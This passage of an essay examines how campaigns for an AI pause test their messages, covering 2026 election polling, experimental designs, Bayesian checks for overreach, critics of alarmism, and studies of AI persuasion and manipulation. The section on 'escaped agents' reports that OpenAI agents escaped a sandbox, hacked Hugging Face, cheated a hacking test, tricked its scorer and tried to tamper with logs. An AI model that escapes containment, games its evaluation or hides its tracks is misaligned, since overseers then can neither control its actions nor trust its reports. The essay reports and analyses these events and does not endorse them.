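These results don't establish that data centres won votes. Asking voters whether something was a factor in their vote can mislead in the same way as asking people whether information changed their minds, since voters can name any issue on which they agree with their candidate, and can name several. According to CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

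Republicans provide a better test, because their party loyalty and their opinion of data centres favoured different candidates. Most of them opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. The National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave'* (2026) estimates that 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024. If so few switched, AI can't have caused much switching. It could have persuaded some Republicans to stay at home, but exit polls don't interview people who didn't vote.

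The Democrats' gains also have strong rival explanations. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and found that most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 of the roughly 80,000 voters in the AP Voter Poll wanted their vote to express opposition to him. About 7 in 10 voters under 30 backed Democrats, after splitting roughly evenly in 2024. Young voters were more likely than older ones to be voting against Trump, so this shift may not be due to AI, even though some polls found young people especially wary of it.

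In CBS News' earlier polling, opposition to data centres came largely from worries about the environment and resources, so a vote against a data centre isn't a vote for a pause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found concern about AI in both parties and suggested that either could benefit by convincing the public it had the right approach. The 2026 results can't show whether a candidate who proposed a pause would benefit. To find out, a campaign could randomly choose which precincts receive its leaflets about a pause and compare the official vote counts.

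### Measuring all three losses at once

A single experiment could test whether effects survive opposing messages, fade over time and lead to action. Researchers would invite the same people to three surveys, each including questions on other subjects to make the purpose less obvious.

| Survey | What participants read | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| First | A random half read a case for a pause; the rest read an unrelated text | Support for a pause, before and after reading |
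| Two weeks later | A random half of each group read a case against a pause, about either China or lost medical advances; the rest read an unrelated text | Support for a pause |
| Six weeks after the first | Nothing | Support for a pause, the three most important issues, and signatures on real petitions |

Opponents of a pause will speak whether or not the campaign does, so the most useful comparison is between people who all read the case against it:

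effect under opposition = support after both cases − support after only the case against

In the last survey, participants could sign a petition for a pause, sign one against it, or skip both. With their consent, researchers would record completed signatures rather than clicks. The petition against a pause would show whether a message also mobilises opponents, since a message that adds 30 signatures for a pause and 40 against it would leave the campaign worse off.

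The experiment would need to start with about 18,000 people. If 70% complete all three surveys, and answers at the beginning and end correlate at 0.6, it would have 80% power to detect a 2-point effect, six weeks later, of reading the case for a pause, averaged over people who did and didn't read the opposing case. It could also detect a rise in petition signatures from 2% to about 2.8%. Among only those who read the opposing case, who are half the participants, the effect would have to be about 2.8 points to be detected. At $2.50 per completed survey, the experiment would cost about $112,000 if 80% return for the second survey.

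Dropouts could bias the comparison, for example if the case for a pause irritates opponents so much that they ignore later invitations. Researchers should compare return rates and earlier opinions across the groups. A campaign that can't afford the full experiment could re-invite everyone from a test it has already run, including the control group, and offer them the petitions.

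## When a message persuades more than its evidence warrants

A campaign could run its tests flawlessly and still mislead people, because a test that measures only persuasion selects the most persuasive message, whatever the reason it persuades. The message may explain good evidence clearly, or it may tell a true story that leaves people with a false impression.

To see how strong this pressure can be, split each message's effect into a warranted part, which the evidence justifies, and an unwarranted part, which comes from everything else. If the two parts vary independently from message to message, and both follow bell curves, the unwarranted part makes up this share of the winning message's lead over the average one:

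share = variance of the unwarranted part / (variance of the warranted part + variance of the unwarranted part)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warranted part has a standard deviation of 1 point and the unwarranted part one of 2 points. The unwarranted share is then 4 / (1 + 4), or 80%. The best of ten messages will typically beat the average message by about 3.4 points, of which about 2.8 are unwarranted. Retesting the winner on new participants corrects for luck but doesn't remove the unwarranted part, because the message will give them the same false impression.

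Nobody appears to have measured these two standard deviations for messages about AI. If messages differ mainly in how good their evidence is, testing will mostly pick out the better arguments. A campaign can't know whether this is true of its own messages unless it measures more than persuasion.

### How far evidence should move someone

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies:

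odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the danger is real / probability of the evidence if it isn't)

Someone who puts the danger at 10% is giving odds of 1 to 9. If a message presents evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, their odds should become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If they move to 50% instead, their odds are 1 to 1, and they are treating the evidence as nine times as likely if the danger is real. The same evidence should take someone else from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%, so researchers need to do the calculation for each participant rather than for the average.

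People usually disagree about the right ratio, often for the same reasons they disagree about the danger. Researchers could ask a panel of both worried and sceptical experts to estimate it before the test. If the sceptics said 1.2 and the worried experts said 4, a participant who began at 10% should end up between 12% and 31%. A participant who ended up at 50% would have overreacted even by the worried experts' estimate.

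The ratio also depends on how the campaign found its evidence. Suppose a group searches hundreds of AI incidents for the most alarming one. It might have a 95% chance of finding a frightening incident if the danger is real and a 90% chance if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should then raise that to only about 10.5% just from learning that the group found one. The details of the incident may justify a bigger change, but readers who don't know about the search may assume the incident is typical.

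But participants may not believe the probabilities they state. The median participant in AI Impacts' poll put the risk from AI at about 11% before reading anything. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog suspected that people give higher figures than they believe, because the world would look quite different if ordinary people believed there was a one-in-nine chance of extinction. A participant whose estimate jumps to 50% may be expressing alarm rather than a belief they would act on.

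A message can also persuade people less than it should. In that poll, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points, which is a ratio of only about 1.1 for someone who started at 11%. Anyone who considers the arguments strong would conclude that participants underreacted.

Bayes' rule applies to beliefs about the danger, not to support for a pause. Two people who both put the danger at 18% can reasonably disagree about a pause if one of them cares more about delaying new medicines. To test whether a message persuades more than its evidence warrants, researchers therefore have to measure what people believe about the danger, even if campaigners only care about the policy.

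### Outcomes that could catch overreach

Factual questions are the easiest check to run. After reading the message, participants answer questions about what it said and didn't say. The most useful questions are about conclusions that a hurried reader might draw. For example, a true story about a failed laboratory test could leave people thinking that a product had injured someone.

Researchers can also measure certainty by asking participants for the lowest and highest probabilities they find plausible, as well as their best estimate. One message might reasonably move someone's best estimate from 10% to 20%. But if it also narrows their range from 1–50% to 18–22%, they have become far more certain than one message could justify.

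Another check is whether people can still tell sound claims from unsound ones:

discernment = share of sound claims accepted − share of unsound claims accepted

Suppose the control group accepts 50% of the sound claims about AI and 30% of the unsound ones, while people who read the message accept 65% and 45%. Discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 20 points in both groups. The message has made people more likely to believe negative claims about AI, but no better at judging which ones are true.

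Researchers can also check whether a message would work just as well for a false claim. In a 2017 essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, such as rhetoric and violence, which serve any side, from asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which work better for the side that is right. In a survey, asymmetry is the difference between the effects of a sound argument and an unsound one in the same style. A difference near zero would mean that the style accounts for the whole effect.

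The unsound version needs a flaw that readers could notice, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from its facts. If researchers invent an incident instead, most readers can't tell that it's false, and the test will measure how much they trust news reports. Researchers would also have to tell participants about the flaw afterwards.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and gives people facts and reasons they can examine. Manipulation bypasses people's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting their biases. This distinction is about how a method treats the listener rather than which side it helps, as in Alexander's, but a method that helps people examine reasons should usually meet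 both standards.

A last check is whether people still hold the new belief after reading the best objection to it, ideally written by someone who agrees with the objection. People may react to the presence of any objection, as AI Impacts' participants may have done. To test for this, researchers could give half the readers the best objection and the other half a weak one of the same length. If both versions remove the message's effect, the strength of the objection isn't the reason.

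### The escaped agents

Engagious found the story of OpenAI's escaped agents very persuasive in its second round of dial tests, on 13 and 20 August 2026. The story is a good case for these checks because detailed reports on the incident came out shortly afterwards. Engagious summarised the story as an OpenAI model escaping its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacking others and using deception.

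Two reports followed on 26 August, a 37-page one from OpenAI and a 91-page one from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reports support the outline of Engagious's story. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of its infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

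The claim of deception holds up as well. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents found a universal way to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym within four hours. They then worked for days on tricking the test's scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel, so Engagious's singular "model" if anything understates what happened.

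But someone who heard only this outline could easily conclude, wrongly, that ChatGPT had broken loose and attacked a company out of malice. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and the main model involved was an internal research model that the public couldn't use. The models were pursuing a test score. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's technical report claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe (OpenAI, 2026).

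Other details make the incident more worrying than the outline suggests. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) as much as of security. An accurate account would include both kinds of detail.

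The story is strong evidence that AI companies can't always contain their agents, but weaker evidence that AI will threaten humanity. Someone who expects AI never to be more than a nuisance might still expect agents to hack something when a company tests their hacking with reduced safeguards. If the likelihood ratio is ten for the claim about containment and two for the claim about humanity, a listener who began at 10% on both should move to 53% on containment and 18% on the threat to humanity. Engagious described the effect as "science fiction becoming science reality", although only the escape had happened.

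Engagious reported no measures of accuracy, so nobody can tell how many participants drew the wrong conclusions. A follow-up could use the five checks like this:

| Check | What participants would see | Sign of overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Were the usual safeguards on? What were the agents trying to do? Was anyone physically hurt? | Many confident wrong answers |
| Certainty | Lowest and highest plausible chance that people permanently lose control of AI | A much narrower range after a single incident |
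| Discernment | "Companies can't always contain their agents" and "AI systems now attack people on purpose" | Agreement rises equally for both |
| Unsound version | The same story, concluding that AI systems hate people | It persuades as well as the sound version |
| Best objection | OpenAI's claim about its guardrails, with the details of the test | The objection removes most of the effect and a feeble one doesn't |

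A campaign that checks its script against these reports is relying partly on the company it criticises. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to a copy of the report's opening on beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent six days at the company, and they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* criticised the company for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

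Engagious wrote that the "full extent" of the incident became known between its two rounds, but both reports appeared after the second round. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* found no public results from outside investigators by 16 August. The script therefore had to depend largely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had said about themselves.

Those accounts changed. In July, Fortune described the models as looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, whereas Greenblatt's August summary mainly describes them tricking the scorer. Dubach argues that plain language "must preserve uncertainty", and that organisations should publish dated corrections instead of silently changing their claims. A campaign could follow that advice by dating its script and correcting it openly when a new report comes out.

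### Manufactured alarm

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacked message testing in two posts titled *The AI Panic Campaign*. According to Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she argues that groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory test narratives to make AI seem more dangerous and win support for severe restrictions. She also objects to tailoring messages to political groups. The organizations had found, for instance, that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" worked better on Democrats.

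She is right that some of these tests began with the conclusion. In *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, Nik Samoylov said he aimed to test narratives that could convince people of the need for a moratorium. He was testing which messages persuade people, not whether a moratorium is a good idea. But he had presumably reached his view of the danger before he tested anything, and he announced the testing publicly, which a secret operation would be unlikely to do. Whether the alarm is "manufactured" depends on whether the danger is real, which a message test can't establish.

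In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) objects more narrowly to organisations that survey the public for whatever message will turn people against AI. He respects people who sincerely believe that AI may cause extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a British study in which warnings of extinction largely failed while messages about warfare and the environment did better, and he expects many more messages on those topics.

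Ng's best example is data centres. He argues that they are very efficient for the work they do and that the public already thinks them far worse for the environment than they are. If he is right, choosing themes by how well they persuade would favour the environment, even though a check for accuracy would rule it out. Brodeur and colleagues' negative texts about AI and the environment did shift people's beliefs a long way. Misplaced caution can also kill people, and Ng argues that exaggerated fears of nuclear power led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. But the comparison assumes that fears about AI are exaggerated too, which is the point in dispute.

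Critics have had to adjust to the evidence that warnings of extinction persuade few people. A 2026 post by Weiss-Blatt, listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC*, is titled *Study: The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings*. If the title is right, years of testing those warnings can't have caused much public panic. Her concern about testing would still apply to whatever themes campaigns use next.

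Introducing the essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht writes that people hold strong opinions on AI that they "sometimes refuse to interrogate". Their research on consequence insensitivity gives some support to this, but it didn't test campaign messages. Stating in a message what would end the pause at least invites people to consider when they would change their minds. Campaigns could ask people that question after each test and reject messages that make them less willing to answer.

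### False alarms and trust

Some critics fear that failed warnings will make people ignore later ones. The more confident a failed warning was, the more it should reduce trust. Suppose a campaign says there is a 10% chance of a disaster this year, and a reader thinks the campaign is equally likely to be well informed or exaggerating. If it is well informed, the real chance is 10%. If it is exaggerating, the real chance is 1%. When the year passes without a disaster, the reader's confidence that the campaign is well informed should fall from 50% to about 48%. If the campaign had said 90%, and the real chance under exaggeration were still 1%, that confidence should fall to about 9%.

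Small losses of trust add up. Ten separate warnings of this kind, each giving a 10% chance of disaster and none followed by one, should reduce trust from 50% to about 28%. If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would be left to give the campaign credit, so campaigns can only earn trust through smaller predictions, such as that agents will escape from tests.

Evidence is mixed on whether warnings about AI have already reduced trust. In *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt predicted that the campaign about extinction might backfire in 2024, and the title of her Techdirt review of that year refers to a backlash. But the share of Americans who name AI as a likely cause of human extinction rose between 2022 and 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more communication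 about existential risk. Many things other than failed warnings could explain that fall, including a change in who answered or in the question's wording.

Alarm could also have rarer and worse effects. Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who expect an apocalypse may become more willing to commit or support extreme acts. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The suspect had earlier told journalists that AI would probably lead to human extinction.

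An attack doesn't by itself show that rhetoric caused it, but message tests are poorly suited to detecting whether rhetoric leads to violence. If one reader in 100,000 responded by planning an attack, a test with 24,000 participants would probably include no such reader. Researchers could still ask participants whether violence against AI companies is ever acceptable, and drop any message that raises the share who say yes. Abrams's argument applies to accurate warnings too, since a true statement that everyone is in danger could affect an unstable person the same way a false one could.

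### In defence of testing

Defenders of testing reply that accurate warnings don't spread by themselves and can't inform people who never see them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another creator received 1.6 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". View counts don't show that a message is true or persuasive.

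Supporters of caution aren't the only people who study persuasion. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by Teneo, a firm that advises companies, is about how to win the public argument for AI in Britain, which isn't the same as opposing regulation. In the foreword, a former chairman and chief executive of the Conservative Party recalls how tempting it was for politicians to rely on gut instinct about what would persuade the public. If only one side learned to explain itself well, the public could end up with a distorted picture even if everyone told the truth.

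That argument justifies careful presentation more than exaggeration. If both sides exaggerate, their messages may cancel out on average, but the public will still learn little about AI. Alexander similarly argued that a side that is right but relies on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence.

Staying silent about a worry can also mislead. If experts who privately expect a catastrophe talk only about biased algorithms, listeners may reasonably conclude that those experts see no greater danger. PauseAI says some AI governance organisations hide how worried they are for the sake of credibility. It tells its volunteers not to do the same, because if everybody does, "no-one is left to speak the truth".

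PauseAI's advice to show emotion is harder to defend. Showing fear helps any side persuade people, and someone can be just as sincerely afraid of vaccines as of AI. But showing fear can be honest, because a speaker who hides it conceals how seriously they take their own argument. It becomes misleading if the speaker exaggerates their fear or if listeners treat it as additional evidence about AI.

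Emphasising uncertainty does more to keep a message accurate. PauseAI's guide for volunteers advises against saying that AI *will* take over or that it will reach human level by a given year, which also avoids the kind of confident predictions that damage trust most when they prove wrong. The guide is less careful elsewhere, where it recommends saying that AI models are "digital brains" and that existing harms "will only get worse". The "digital brains" metaphor might lead people to think that AI is conscious, though the guide also says that AI needn't be sentient to be dangerous. Testers could find out whether listeners take it that way by asking them one factual question.

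### What testing adds to persuasion

Most of these objections apply to persuasion in general. A preacher or novelist who has never run a survey can frighten people with a falsehood, lose their trust through false alarms, inspire someone to violence or harden people's opinions. Testing can reduce some of these dangers, because a campaign that asks its test audience factual questions will discover misunderstandings it would otherwise miss.

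The pressure to choose messages that persuade more than their evidence warrants comes mainly from testing itself. Even if a campaign's writers are honest and avoid every false sentence, the campaign will still choose a misleading text if it scores highest. Politicians do something similar when they keep the lines that get applause, but they compare fewer lines and get less reliable feedback. Campaigns can counter this pressure by requiring messages to meet a standard of accuracy. For example, they could first reject every message that raises the share of readers with a false belief by more than 2 percentage points, then compare how persuasive the remaining messages are.

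Testing also makes it easier for a campaign to give reasons that aren't its own. A group might want a pause to prevent extinction, find that jobs are a more popular theme, and stop mentioning extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* defends opening with concrete harms without denying the catastrophic risk, and choosing where to begin is not dishonest. The message becomes deceptive if listeners would be surprised to learn why the group wants the policy. One way to check is to ask what the group would do if the harm it talks about disappeared. If it would still demand a pause after a government guaranteed everyone's income, its audience ought to know why.

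The same standard helps with tailored messages. A campaign can honestly tell Republicans that AI is dangerous and Democrats that it could be superintelligent, because both can be true, but it can't honestly tell one audience that a pause would last six months and another that it would be permanent. Publishing all the versions together would let journalists and opponents spot such contradictions.

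### AI systems as persuaders

AI systems could make selection much stronger, because they can write and adapt messages well and more cheaply than people can. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than laypeople and elite debaters. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. AI was also better than the canvassers at getting people to give money to charity.

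People who were asked to donate rated AI above the canvassers on all seven qualities that the researchers thought might encourage giving. These included stirring emotion, making people anticipate regret and explaining what a donation would achieve. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how much of AI's advantage came from giving people better reasons. A message full of facts may also contain false claims. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

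Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Others read cards that argued for one side. The researchers gave two versions of the model the same hidden goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

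In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions were more effective than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to say they would sign a petition, with no significant difference between the two. This is good news for campaigns that want to avoid manipulation. But the first version did better on some measures in the studies of investments and supplements, so the result may not apply to every subject.

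Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned other people or made participants doubt what was going on around them. If those tactics caused the differences, a campaign that selected messages only for persuasiveness would drop the appeals to fear and keep the attacks on opponents. But the researchers didn't randomise individual tactics, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

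Their count of manipulative tactics is also only a rough guide to manipulation. It includes appeals to fear, but an accurate warning about something dangerous will often frighten people and still leave them free to examine the evidence. A campaign that screened its messages with this count might reject a fair account of the Hugging Face incident and accept a calm, misleading one.

Using AI to write more messages would also increase selection pressure. In the invented example at the start, the best of ten messages beat the average by 3.4 points, of which 2.8 were unwarranted. The best of a thousand would beat it by about 7.2 points, of which 5.8 would be unwarranted. PauseAI forbids volunteers to publish AI-generated content as their own, because critics could call them hypocrites, but lets them use AI to develop ideas. A volunteer could therefore ask a chatbot for a thousand arguments and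 rewrite the most persuasive one by hand without breaking the rule or checking whether the argument misleads people.
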